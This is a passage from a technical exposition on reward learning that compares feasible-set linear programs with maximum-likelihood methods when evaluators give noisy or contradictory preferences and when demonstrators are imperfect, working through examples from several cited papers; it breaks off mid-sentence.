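Neither paper tests the linear program on data that violates its own assumption. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could have given it their 2,000 noisy answers, and Kim and colleagues could have replaced the greedy evaluator in their simulation with a Bradley-Terry one.

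## Wrong and contradictory labels in a feasible set

The linear program needs no preference curve, but it assumes a limit on how wrong the evaluator's answers can be. Kim and colleagues let the rejected trajectory's return exceed the chosen one's by at most the slack $\epsilon_r$, so the true reward satisfies every constraint if and only if no answer is wrong by more than $\epsilon_r$. A greedy evaluator meets this condition with zero slack. An evaluator who sometimes presses the wrong key meets it only if every such mistake is between trajectories whose returns differ by at most $\epsilon_r$.

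### What contradictory answers do to the set

Suppose several answers compare A with B, and they don't all agree. The answers for A require $G_r(B)-G_r(A)\le\epsilon_r$, and the answers for B require $G_r(A)-G_r(B)\le\epsilon_r$. Together they give

$$|G_r(A)-G_r(B)|\le\epsilon_r.$$

With zero slack, A and B must have equal reward, and with negative slack, no reward is feasible. The number of answers on each side makes no difference, so a 9 to 1 split in favour of A gives the same constraint as one in favour of B.

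If every pair has received both answers, all the constraints have this form. If a reward satisfies these constraints and the limits of −1 and 1 on each step reward, so does its negative. The feasible set therefore gives no information about the order of any two options. For any new comparison, the linear program finds a smallest gap of $-c$ and a largest gap of $c$, for some number $c$.

Contradictions are common even with fairly careful evaluators. If each answer is wrong with a probability of 10% and each pair gets 10 answers, the chance that a pair has both kinds is

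$$1-0.9^{10}-0.1^{10}\approx 65\%.$$

The chance that a pair has contradictory answers is 90% with 22 answers per pair and 99% with 44. More data makes maximum likelihood more precise, but in a feasible set it undoes what earlier answers had established. An evaluator who follows the Bradley-Terry model produces fewer contradictions on easy questions, where the reward gap is large. With 10 answers per pair, about 6.5% of pairs are contradictory at a gap of 5, compared with 96% at a gap of 1. But the model always leaves some chance of a wrong answer, so every pair eventually becomes contradictory as answers accumulate.

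The remaining 35% of pairs can be forced into ties too. If A must tie with B and B with C, then A must tie with C, even if all 10 answers about A and C agree. In an example with ten options, each with its own reward, and 10 answers for each of the 45 pairs, a 10% error rate and zero slack give a more than 99.9% chance that contradictory pairs force all ten options to tie.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, even fewer contradictions can rule out all weights except zero. Each contradictory pair forces the weight vector to be perpendicular to the feature difference between the two options. With two features, such as accuracy and politeness, two contradictory pairs leave only weights of zero if their feature differences point along different lines.

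### Evaluators who want different things

Labels can contradict each other even when no evaluator makes a mistake. Two greedy evaluators with different rewards give opposite labels wherever their preferences differ, and with zero slack every disputed pair becomes a tie, so one dissenter among a thousand evaluators has the same effect as five hundred. Maximum likelihood accounts for how many labels favor each side, and it ranks options by Borda count when all pairs are equally common.

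In the earlier example, 60% of evaluators rank A over B over C and 40% rank B over C over A. The two groups disagree about how A compares with B and with C, so A must tie with both. B and C must then tie as well, although everyone prefers B to C.

The feasible set also contains only the zero reward in the example from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* where maximum likelihood reverses a unanimous preference between two near-duplicates. It avoids that reversal only because the zero reward scores all responses equally. Hollender and Kraiczy trace the maximum-likelihood failure to disputed feature differences that span the whole space. The two sides' answers then penalize large weights in every direction, which acts like a limit on the size of the weights. In a hard-constraint set with zero slack, the same condition forces the weights to be zero.

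One way out is to impose constraints only where everyone agrees. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* builds a voting rule on this idea, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It uses a linear program to test whether any weights can produce a given list of preferences, by requiring

$$r(a)\ge r(b)+1$$

for every preference of $a$ over $b$ on the list. Since nothing limits the size of the weights, the margin of 1 excludes ties without excluding any strict ranking.

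The list starts with the unanimous preferences, which never conflict because each evaluator's own weights satisfy them all. The rule then counts how many majority contests each option wins. Among the options that some feasible reward ranks first, it gives first place to the one with the most wins. It adds that placement to the list and repeats the process for second place and so on. For $m$ options, it solves on the order of $m^2$ small linear programs. The final order satisfies every unanimous preference, and it matches the majority's order whenever the majority preferences form a ranking that some weights can produce.

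The paper proves that any rule with linear rewards that uses only the majority's choice in each comparison will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. When evaluators disagree, replacing each set of answers with the majority's answer therefore isn't enough, and the unanimous preferences have to be included separately.

Majority answers work better against random slips. With a 10% error rate and nine answers per pair, the majority is wrong for about one pair in 1,100. That is still a problem for hard constraints, because with 1,000 pairs the chance that every majority is right is only 41%. Slips do less harm to constraints based on unanimous answers, because a stray answer usually removes a constraint instead of adding a false one. Both approaches need many answers to the same question.

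### Widening the slack

Kim and colleagues introduced the slack because conflicting answers can lead to the zero reward. A positive slack keeps the set from shrinking to a single point, but it also admits any ordering, provided the rewards are small enough. The set alone therefore doesn't settle any comparison between trajectories that differ in their discounted visits.

The feasible set includes the true reward at its full size only if the slack is at least the largest difference in true return among the mislabeled pairs. If true returns differ by at most 10 and one evaluator mislabeled a pair that differs by 8, the slack must be at least 8. A slack of 8 also admits the true reward multiplied by −0.8.

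With a smaller slack, the feasible set still contains the true reward if it is scaled down enough, but it also contains the negative of that scaled-down reward. If the labels for a pair contradict each other, the reward gap between the two options can't exceed the slack in either direction, whereas a unanimous pair has no such limit on the preferred side. The set therefore reflects which preferences were unanimous, but not which option the majority preferred in a contradictory pair.

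A single contradictory pair also limits Kim and colleagues' method of choosing the slack by gradually reducing it. Any negative slack leaves the set empty, so the search can't go below zero. It can end at zero, where ties spread, or at a positive value, where the set leaves every comparison undecided. Getting a ranking from a set with positive slack requires another rule for picking a reward.

Outside their comparison with maximum likelihood, Kim and colleagues did use noisy answers in the program that combines comparisons with demonstrations. A simulated Bradley-Terry evaluator gave the answers in the same environments, where its answers are close to random guesses. The slack was $0.01/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of trajectories. They report that adding these answers improved the results over demonstrations alone, and that graded answers, which always ranked the pair correctly, improved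 them more. Because the demonstrations also supplied constraints, these results don't show how well the program would work with noisy comparisons alone.

### Minimizing the total slack

A better repair gives each answer its own slack and makes the total as small as possible:

$$\min_{r,\;\xi\ge0}\;\sum_n\xi_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad G_r(\tau_n^{\text{chosen}})-G_r(\tau_n^{\text{rejected}})\ge1-\xi_n.$$

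This is still a linear program if the reward is linear in its parameters, and it always has a solution. The smallest slack that satisfies a constraint is $\max(0,\,1-\text{gap})$, where the gap is the chosen option's reward minus the rejected option's. This function is the hinge loss, so the program is the same as ranking by hinge loss, a standard method in machine learning.

For a single pair, let $p$ be the share of answers that prefer A, and let $g$ be A's lead over B. The average slack is

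$$p\max(0,1-g)+(1-p)\max(0,1+g).$$

Between $g=-1$ and $g=1$ this equals $1-(2p-1)g$, which falls as $g$ rises if A has the majority. Beyond $g=1$ the majority's answers need no slack, but the dissenters' answers need more as $g$ grows, so the total rises at a rate of $1-p$. The best gap is therefore 1 for any majority short of unanimity, which means the program recovers the majority's choice but not its size. A 51% majority and a 99% majority both give a reward gap of 1, whereas maximum likelihood would give gaps of 0.04 and 4.6.

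The margin of 1 is essential. Without it, the average slack becomes $p\max(0,-g)+(1-p)\max(0,g)$, which is lowest at $g=0$ unless the answers are unanimous, so the degenerate reward would return.

With more than two options, the size of each majority matters again, but not usefully. Gao and Zhou (2012) point out in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* that three options can't all be exactly one margin apart, because if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2. The program has to compromise, and it can do this by making two options tie.

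Suppose an evaluator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and prefers A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and A to C 77.8% of the time. With unlimited answers and equal numbers for each pair, minimizing the total slack gives A and B the same reward, one margin above C. Raising A by a small amount $h$ would reduce the slack on comparisons with B by $0.2h$. But it would increase the slack on comparisons with C by $0.222h$, because A already leads C by the full margin and 22.2% of those answers favor C. Maximum likelihood recovers all three rewards from the same data.

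Gao and Zhou prove that the hinge loss fails in this way in a closely related ranking problem, whereas minimizing the logistic loss gives the right order with enough data. In the example, the failure is limited to ties. When pairs are equally common and better options have higher win rates against every opponent, the program never ranks a worse option above a better one, because swapping the two would reduce the total slack.

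When evaluators disagree, the linear program follows neither majority rule nor the Borda count. In the example with groups of 60% and 40%, it again gives A and B the same reward, one margin above C. Maximum likelihood ranks B first, and a majority prefers A.

### When the reward is restricted

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features can turn these ties into reversals, even when every error is random. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) studies an example by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio in which a linear rule classifies every case correctly until someone flips a random share of the labels. The example translates directly into comparisons.

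Suppose an evaluator gives accuracy a weight of 2 and politeness a weight of 1, and picks the worse response 10% of the time, no matter how much worse it is. The table shows how the better response differs from the worse one in three kinds of question.

| Share of questions | Difference in accuracy | Difference in politeness | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 25% | 1 | 5 | 7 |
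| 50% | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If the evaluator never slipped, weights of $(1,0)$ would satisfy every constraint with no slack. With the slips, the total slack is lowest at weights of $(0.05,\,0.19)$. The learned reward then weights politeness more heavily than accuracy and gets the third kind of question wrong, which makes up half of all questions.

The easy questions cause this. Under weights of $(1,0)$, a slip on a question with a gap of 20 needs a slack of 21. Shrinking the weight on accuracy can remove most of that slack, but the weight on politeness must then rise to keep the margin on the second kind of question. Together these changes lower the average slack from 0.675 to 0.656 but reverse the ranking on the third kind.

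Maximum likelihood narrowly makes the same mistake here. It fits weights of about $(0.15,\,0.18)$ and predicts that people choose the better response in the third kind of question 49% of the time. As van Rooyen and colleagues explain, Long and Servedio's result covers a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic loss, so choosing between the two methods doesn't avoid this mistake.

In simulations with 800 training examples, van Rooyen and colleagues found that the hinge loss misclassified 15% of cases on average when 10% of the labels were flipped and 42% when 40% were. Without flips it made no errors. (The paper prints a setting of 1/2 for the example's one parameter, but the failure requires a value below 1/6, as its own proof states. The table above corresponds to 1/20.)

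They also prove that random flips do no harm when the learner can give each case any score. That guarantee doesn't fully extend to rewards, even when each option has its own, because the scores here are gaps between options, and those gaps have to add up across options. This constraint forced A and B to tie in the Bradley-Terry example.

Disagreement among evaluators causes reversals too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that with linear rewards, both the hinge and logistic losses can reverse a unanimous preference. In its example, one group values $x_1+x_2$ and the other values $-x_1$. When the first group makes up more than two thirds of evaluators, but not all of them, the total-slack program learns a reward close to $x_1$ alone. It therefore scores the option everyone prefers below its near-duplicate. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the result to polynomial rewards, but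 only for strictly convex losses. The hinge loss is piecewise linear, so their extension doesn't settle whether more flexible rewards would help here.

### Cutting by vote

In the total-slack program, a single answer to an easy question can count 21 times as much as the margin. Counting each wrong answer once, however wrong it is, would prevent this. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a vote.

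The method collects answers in batches of $N$. Each answer counts as one vote for every reward that agrees with it, and a tie counts as agreement. Let $V_i(r)$ be the number of votes for reward $r$ from batch $i$. The plain version keeps only rewards with all $N$ votes, which gives the usual feasible set with zero slack. By Lemma 5.1, one false answer is enough to remove the true reward, and it is never added back because later batches can only shrink the set.

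The robust version assumes that at most a share $\alpha$ of the answers in any batch are false, rounded up to a whole number of answers. It keeps every reward with

$$V_i(r)\ge\lfloor(1-\alpha)N\rfloor.$$

Lemma 5.2 states that the true reward then remains in the feasible set after every batch. The proof is that at most $\lceil\alpha N\rceil$ answers are false, so at least $\lfloor(1-\alpha)N\rfloor$ are correct, and each correct answer counts as a vote for the true reward. This holds regardless of which answers are false or how large the gaps are.

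With three answers and $\alpha=1/3$, for example, the method keeps every reward that agrees with at least two of them. This set is the union of three regions, one for each pair of answers, so it need not be convex, and linear programming no longer applies. Xie and colleagues use neural networks as rewards and search the set by gradient descent.

The algorithm maintains 16 networks and repeats these steps:

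1. Plan new behaviour for the robot using the average of the networks' rewards, and cut the resulting trajectories into short clips.
2. Ask the evaluator about pairs of clips on which more than a quarter of the networks disagree with the rest, until there are 10 answers.
3. Train the networks to reach the required number of votes in every batch so far, using a smooth approximation to the vote count.
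4. Discard any network that fails the exact count, and replace it with a slightly altered copy of one that passed.

A reward that is the same everywhere ties every pair, so it gets all the votes in the exact count and the lemmas never exclude it. The smooth approximation counts a tie as only half a vote, which has the useful side effect of pushing the networks away from this degenerate reward.

Xie and colleagues also bound the number of questions needed to predict the evaluator's answers with an error rate of at most $\epsilon$. The bound grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ when other quantities are fixed, so each halving of the error rate adds roughly the same number of questions. They prove this bound only for evaluators who are never wrong. The robust version is guaranteed to keep the true reward in the set, but there is no guarantee on how quickly it removes other rewards.

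### Results against a Bradley-Terry baseline

Xie and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. A program answered questions according to the true reward, then flipped a random selection of the answers in each batch. The baseline trained its networks with a Bradley-Terry loss on the same kind of questions. The table shows the true reward the robots earned in three tasks, averaged over five runs. Each cell lists the baseline's figure first, then the vote method's.

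| Task | No false answers | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-Swingup | 143 / 138 | 101 / 137 | 52 / 131 | 43 / 111 |
| Walker-Walk | 444 / 459 | 421 / 441 | 402 / 447 | 277 / 417 |
| Humanoid-Standup | 107 / 135 | 86 / 148 | 84 / 118 | 69 / 107 |

On Walker-Walk, where a planner given the true reward scores 473, the baseline and the vote method have similar scores when all the answers are right. With 30% false answers, the baseline loses more than a third of its score and the vote method loses about a tenth. The vote method also does better than the baseline with 20% false answers on three harder tasks, two with a robot hand and one with a four-legged robot.

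This is good evidence that vote-based cutting can withstand random errors that would ruin an ordinary feasible set. It is weaker evidence against maximum likelihood. In all these runs, Xie and colleagues set the assumed share of false answers equal to the true share. They gave the baseline no such information, although a Bradley-Terry model can easily include a constant error rate. The baseline also averaged 3 networks instead of 16. False answers also did more harm than the fall in scores shows, because the Walker-Walk runs used 80 batches without them and 120 batches at a rate of 20%.

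In an ablation on Walker-Walk with 20% of the answers false, assuming that none were false reduced performance sharply, as Lemma 5.1 would suggest. Assuming 30% made little difference. Xie and colleagues expect that assuming a higher share of false answers generally requires more questions, because each batch then removes less of the set. An engineer who doesn't know the error rate should therefore guess somewhat high.

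The lemma requires the limit on false answers to hold in every batch, so a correct guess of the average error rate isn't enough. If each answer is wrong independently with a probability of 20%, about a third of batches of 10 contain more than two false answers. To keep the true reward in the feasible set through 120 such batches with 99% probability, the threshold would have to allow seven false answers per batch. At that threshold, a reward whose predictions were random would pass a given batch 94% of the time.

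Larger batches help because the share of false answers in each stays closer to the average. If the same 1,200 answers are split into 12 batches of 100, with up to 35 false answers allowed per batch, the true reward stays in the feasible set with probability above 98%. A random guesser passes a batch only 0.2% of the time. In the experiments, batch sizes from 5 to 20 gave similar results when 20% of answers were false, so the networks evidently learned something useful even from small batches.

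Real mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly. The algorithm selects pairs of clips on which its networks' predictions differ. As the networks improve, these will increasingly be clips of nearly equal value, which people compare least reliably. The share of false labels could therefore rise during training and exceed a limit that was safe at the start. These mistakes would be small, so excluding the true reward from the set might do little harm if similar rewards remain.

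Lasting disagreement among evaluators is harder to accommodate. If 60% of evaluators want one thing and 40% want another, the method can keep the majority's reward by treating the minority's answers as false. This requires assuming that at least 40% of the answers in a batch are false. The method then rules out the minority's reward wherever the two groups consistently disagree, because too few answers support it.

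## Feasible sets from imperfect demonstrators

Demonstrators make mistakes, as evaluators do, but the feasible sets for demonstrations described so far assume an optimal or very nearly optimal demonstrator. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead assume a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour. They keep every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, and they compare this approach with likelihood methods in theory and experiments.

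### A limit for each demonstrator

Let $d_k$ be the occupancy measure of demonstrator $k$, and let $r\cdot d$ be the average reward of a policy with occupancy measure $d$. The demonstrator's suboptimality is the average reward lost compared with the best policy:

$$\text{SubOpt}(r,d_k)=\max_{d}\,r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k.$$

A reward is feasible if $\text{SubOpt}(r,d_k)\le\epsilon_k$ for every demonstrator $k$, where $\epsilon_k$ is the declared limit. In the duality construction described earlier, $\epsilon_k$ is the largest duality gap allowed, so each limit adds one linear constraint. Kim and colleagues also require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which keeps suboptimality between 0 and 1.

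Suppose a robot chooses between two routes, and a demonstrator takes the worse one 70% of the time. If the true reward is 1 for the better route and 0 for the worse one, the demonstrator's suboptimality is 0.7. If we set the limit on suboptimality at 0.7, every reward between 0 and 1 is feasible, even the reversed one, under which the demonstrator loses only 0.3. A limit of 0.1 excludes the true reward. The better route's reward can then exceed the worse one's by at most 0.14, but the worse one's can exceed the better one's by up to 0.33. So a limit high enough to include the true reward rules out no rewards for this demonstrator, and a limit that is too low skews the feasible set towards rewards that favour the demonstrator's mistakes.

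The false limit would not show up as a contradiction, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal and so satisfies any limits. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tightening them gradually, like the slack for comparisons, while monitoring validation performance. This monitoring requires some independent evidence about what good behaviour is.

Requiring rewards to sum to 1 also doesn't solve the scaling problem that positive slack caused for comparisons. Mixing any reward with the constant reward, in shares of 10% and 90%, preserves its ranking of all policies but makes every suboptimality a tenth as large. The mixture therefore satisfies any limits of 0.1 or more, and a smaller share of the original reward satisfies smaller positive limits. So if every limit is positive, the feasible set contains a reward for every ranking of policies that a reward can produce.

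### When another demonstrator shrinks the set

A new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set can only shrink or stay the same. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks exactly when some reward in the set gives the new demonstrator a suboptimality above that demonstrator's limit. A demonstrator who behaves like an earlier one but has a looser limit leaves the set unchanged.

They also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. Let $n$ be the number of state-action pairs that the earlier demonstrators visited, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the new demonstrator's discounted time spent outside those pairs. The set shrinks if

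$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}<\frac{\alpha}{n}.$$

We can see why by using a reward function that gives each visited pair $1/n$ and all other pairs zero. The earlier demonstrators always earn $1/n$, the highest reward available, so this function was feasible whatever their limits. The new demonstrator loses $\alpha/n$ under it, which exceeds the new limit, so the new constraint removes this function from the feasible set.

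This condition is hard to meet. If the earlier demonstrators visited 500 pairs and the new one spends 20% of the time elsewhere, the limit must be below 0.0004. Kim and colleagues use a limit of 0.1 in their experiments, which could meet the condition only if the earlier demonstrators had visited fewer than ten pairs. They point out that the small numbers come from making the rewards sum to 1.

### What the recovery theorems require

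Two theorems bound how suboptimal the true optimal policy can be under any reward in the set. Both assume honest limits. The first is useful when some demonstrator is close to optimal. If $d^*$ is the occupancy measure of the optimal policy, its suboptimality is at most

$$\min\big\{\|d-d^*\|_1+\epsilon\big\},$$

where the minimum covers all weighted averages $d$ of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, and $\epsilon$ is the average of their limits with the same weights. Suboptimality averages in the same way as behaviour, so the mixture is at most $\epsilon$ short of the best. Moving from the mixture to the optimal policy then changes the return by at most the distance between them, because no reward exceeds 1.

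For example, a demonstrator who spends 2% of the time on the wrong state-action pairs is at a distance of 0.04, so with a limit of 0.02, the bound is 0.06. Averaging many poor demonstrators doesn't help, because a deterministic optimal policy is at a corner of the region of possible occupancy measures, and an average can be near a corner only if at least one of the demonstrators is.

The second theorem can hold even when no demonstrator is near-optimal. Suppose the optimal policy is more than $\delta$ suboptimal under some reward $\tilde r$. The theorem requires another reward $r'$ under which the optimal policy is best, and a demonstrator $k$ whose suboptimality under $r'$ is within $\delta$ of its limit $\epsilon_k$. The optimal policy's lead over that demonstrator must also be larger under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$. Under $\tilde r$, the demonstrator then trails the optimal policy by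 more than $\epsilon_k-\delta$, and the optimal policy trails the best policy by more than $\delta$. The demonstrator is therefore more than $\epsilon_k$ suboptimal, so the constraint rules out $\tilde r$. If such an $r'$ and demonstrator exist for every such $\tilde r$, the optimal policy is at most $\delta$ suboptimal under every feasible reward.

Kim and colleagues describe this as a requirement of sufficient coverage, but it takes much more than having someone demonstrate each right choice. Suppose a robot meets 20 junctions equally often, each with a shortcut and a detour, and the true reward is 1/20 for each shortcut. Twenty demonstrators each know a different shortcut and take the detour everywhere else. The best policy earns 0.05 on average and each demonstrator earns 0.0025, so the accurate limit on each demonstrator's shortfall is 0.0475. If the reward were on the detours instead,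 each demonstrator would be right at 19 junctions and fall short by only 0.0025. The reversed reward therefore satisfies every limit, even though the demonstrators together show all the shortcuts.

The rule for selecting one reward from the set must then exclude the reversed one. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximizes the demonstrators' average lead over a baseline policy. If the baseline always takes detours, this rule puts all the reward on shortcuts. Each limit then forces the demonstrator's own shortcut to receive at least 1/20, so the 20 limits determine the true reward exactly. If the baseline chooses at random, the demonstrators take more detours than the baseline does, and the rule puts the reward on detours.

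### Why likelihood favours common behaviour

The main rival is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When actions have certain outcomes, the model makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its return:

$$P(\tau)\propto e^{G_r(\tau)}.$$

The maximum entropy distribution is the most random distribution that visits each feature as often, on average, as the demonstrators do. Finding it is equivalent to fitting the reward by maximum likelihood. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to a feature's weight is the demonstrators' average count of that feature minus the model's average count. Fitting therefore raises the reward for anything the demonstrators do more often than the model predicts.

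This is sensible for predicting habits. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On new trips, its most likely route matched 78.8% of the driver's route by distance, compared with 72.4% for the route expected to be fastest. But habits may be mistakes, and Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that when imperfect demonstrators each contribute the same number of trajectories, the fitted policy achieves exactly their average return.

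That result concerns the random policy in the model. A policy that fully optimizes the learned reward can do better. If demonstrators take the better of two routes 60% of the time, maximum likelihood assigns that route the higher reward, and the optimal policy for that reward takes it every time. Maximum likelihood gets the order wrong when demonstrators choose the worse option more often than the better one.

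Kim and colleagues use this to construct Proposition 3.9. In a version with two routes, one demonstrator takes the better route 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01. Three others always take the worse route and have limits of 1, which exclude no rewards. Under every feasible reward, the worse route's reward exceeds the better route's by at most about 0.01. Maximum entropy with the same noise level for everyone gives all the reward to the worse route, because the better route makes up only about a quarter of the choices.

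The proposition allows each demonstrator's consistency $\beta$ in the likelihood method to be set from the declared limit, as long as $\beta$ is positive and fixed before the fit. Enough bad demonstrators can still outweigh the good one, but the number needed depends heavily on the values of $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 5 for the good demonstrator and 0.01 for the bad ones, it takes more than 900 bad demonstrators to make the worse route lead by 0.5. The feasible set succeeds because it uses the limits to ignore the bad demonstrators completely. A likelihood method could do the same by setting their $\beta$ to zero.

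The proposition's second part concerns methods that fit a Bradley-Terry reward to rankings of demonstrations. One demonstrator always takes the best of three actions, two nearly always take the second, and one always takes the third. In the data, each of the first three demonstrators ranks above the last. Because the rewards must sum to 1, the fit has to divide a fixed total between the first two actions. It gives the whole total to the second action because that action appears in two comparisons and the first appears in only one. The norm bound caused the same kind of failure in the earlier three-option example.

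This construction is rather artificial. It includes an optimal demonstrator with a limit of zero, even though the paper is about learning without one. It also omits comparisons between the best demonstrator and the middling ones, and adding one such comparison is enough to rank the best action first.

### Portals on a grid

In the first experiment, simulated demonstrators cross a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that carry them elsewhere. Each demonstrator knows the right action at some portals and otherwise plans as if the portals did not exist. The learner gets 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator. The table gives the suboptimality of the true optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

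| What the demonstrators know | Number of demonstrators | Linear program | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first knows one portal, and each later one knows one more | 1 → 20 | 0.428 → 0.002 | 0.594 → 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal | 1 → 20 | 0.389 → 0.043 | 0.564 → 0.550 |

Maximum entropy's results are consistent with the explanation about common behaviour. In the first setting, more than half of the 20 demonstrators know each of the first ten portals, so the majority is right at about half of the portals and the fit improves. In the second, only one demonstrator in 20 knows any given portal, and the fit hardly improves.

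The linear program's improvement in the second setting is striking, but the limits may not have caused it. Every demonstrator had a limit of 0.1, including the one who knew all 20 portals, so the experiment never used the method's ability to give demonstrators different limits. With rewards that sum to 1, any reward that gives no state-action pair more than 0.1 satisfies these limits whatever the demonstrators do. The selection rule may therefore account for much of the improvement, and an experiment that kept the rule but removed the limits would show how much.

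Another problem is that the error measure gives a constant reward a perfect score of 0. Measuring how well the learned policy performs under the true reward would avoid this.

Kim and colleagues left the ranking method out of the experiment, saying that it did worse than the other two methods and needs a strict order of demonstrators. The first setting has a natural order, because each demonstrator knows more than the last, so the ranking method's results there would have been informative.

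### Arithmetic with a language model

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer lists one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of the five demonstrators knows one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the others. The test measures how often the trained model scores the correct answer higher than an answer that has a wrong tool name in one line.

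The feasible-set method's win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. It averaged 0.702, compared with 0.323 for maximum entropy. More than half of the feasible-set method's advantage over a coin flip was already present with one demonstrator, before wider coverage could help.

The two methods also received different information in the comparison. The feasible-set method had a baseline, an answer with "unknown" in every line, and maximum entropy did not. Demonstrators depart from this baseline only when they are right, as they do from the always-detour baseline in the junction example.

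Its low win rate is also hard to explain by common behaviour alone. "Unknown" is the most common tool name in the demonstrations, but neither answer in the test contains it. No demonstrator uses a real tool that is wrong for the situation, so a method that rewarded whatever was common in each situation should still prefer the correct tool to a wrong one. The way the language model learned or generalized the reward probably contributed.

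Kim and colleagues call the win rate a proxy because measuring suboptimality directly would require training a policy on the learned scores. A model could rank most of these pairs correctly and still give its highest score to some other bad answer.

### A stronger likelihood baseline

Both experiments ran maximum entropy with a consistency of 1 for every demonstrator. Beliaev and Pedarsani instead estimate each demonstrator's consistency, along with a personal bias added to a shared reward. In a gridworld with five simulated demonstrators, this improved performance over ordinary maximum entropy by 30.3% on average across 121 settings. In one Lunar Lander test, the learned policy earned 1.28 times the return of the best demonstrator, so a likelihood method can outperform its demonstrators.

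Those simulated demonstrators closely matched the method's assumptions, with biases drawn at random around zero. The portals are harder because 19 of the 20 demonstrators make the same mistake at any portal worth using. A learner can't distinguish a bias that nearly everyone shares from the shared reward, and in practice the method penalizes large biases, which pushes the estimate toward counting the mistake as part of the reward. Estimating consistency alone wouldn't fix the two-route example either. The three bad demonstrators agree perfectly, so the likelihood is highest when the learner treats them as experts and the good demonstrator as noise.

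More data can't remove this kind of error. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a generalization of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning that learns from $K$ demonstrators in different environments. If each demonstrator's return can differ from an optimal demonstrator's by up to $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$, the error bound grows by $2K\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$, regardless of the number of samples.

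### The earlier test with one demonstrator

The 2024 linear-programming paper by Kim and colleagues also compared the two approaches on demonstrations. It used the random environments described earlier, where the demonstrator took the better action 52% of the time. Over 200 runs at each sample size, the linear program generally had a lower error than a maximum-likelihood method, and it did better with a slack of $0.001/\sqrt N$ than with $0.01/\sqrt N$.

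However, the likelihood model is correct in this test. The two actions earn 1.0 and 0.9 in every state, so the next state doesn't affect future rewards. A maximum-entropy demonstrator with $\beta=0.8$ would take the better action 52% of the time in every state, as this one does. The linear program allows a slack of at most 0.01, far below the demonstrator's true suboptimality of $0.48\times0.1=0.048$, so the true reward is feasible only after it is scaled down.

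The linear program's advantage therefore can't come from robustness to a wrong likelihood model. It may come from extra information, since a third of its trajectories came from a random policy and it selected the reward under which the demonstrator outscored that policy by the most. In this case, that rule also favours common behaviour, because it rewards the action that the demonstrator takes slightly more than half the time.

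### Adding one optimal demonstrator

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, assume one optimal demonstrator and use imperfect ones to narrow the feasible set of rewards further. Their example is a racing team that can watch a champion as well as test drivers and juniors. The champion's choices show which actions are best, and a known limit on how much worse a slower driver performs shows how much the differences between their choices can matter.

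In the formula given earlier for members of the feasible set, each action that the optimal demonstrator avoids has a penalty $A(s,a)\ge0$. Poiani and colleagues add a linear constraint for each imperfect demonstrator and each starting state $s_0$:

$$\sum_{s,a}n_k(s,a\mid s_0)\,A(s,a)\le\xi_k.$$

Here $n_k$ is the discounted number of times demonstrator $k$ takes the action after starting in $s_0$, and $\xi_k$ is the declared limit on the total discounted return the demonstrator loses. In the two-state example, the optimal demonstrator shows that the first action earns at least as much as the second. An imperfect demonstrator who takes the second action shows that the first earns at most $\xi_k$ more.

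An imperfect demonstrator adds information only if it behaves differently from the optimal one often enough. An action that the demonstrator takes only 1% of the time in a state may have a penalty of up to $100\,\xi_k$. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in some problems, any method needs more samples to estimate the feasible set as such actions become rarer.

The optimal demonstrator greatly restricts the feasible set. A suboptimality limit of zero rules out every reward under which that demonstrator's behaviour is not optimal, including scaled-down copies. In the junction example, a demonstrator who knew all 20 shortcuts would rule out the reversed reward at any scale, but the constant reward would still be feasible.

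## Choosing one reward from a feasible set

A feasible set can contain every reward that fits the evidence, but a robot or chatbot needs a single policy. The rewards in the set usually lead to different policies, so choosing among them requires a criterion beyond the data.

The degenerate reward that is the same everywhere stays feasible however much data is added, unless the slack is negative. If engineers use a solver to find any feasible reward, it may return this one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several well-known algorithms let the optimizer break ties between feasible rewards arbitrarily.

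Extra evidence can exclude the constant reward. Suppose engineers know that demonstrator A outperforms B by at least 0.1, and that B outperforms C by at least 0.05. In their 2026 paper on imperfect demonstrators, Kim and colleagues show that the best policy beats the worst by at least 0.15 under every remaining reward. But the best policy may differ from one remaining reward to another.

If the demonstrator is optimal and the environment stays the same, there is no need to choose a reward, because copying the demonstrator is optimal under every feasible reward. The choice matters when the environment changes, the demonstrators are imperfect, or the evidence consists of comparisons.

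### Maximizing a gap or a margin

Kim and colleagues' rule in both of their papers is to pick the reward under which the demonstrators beat a baseline policy by the most:

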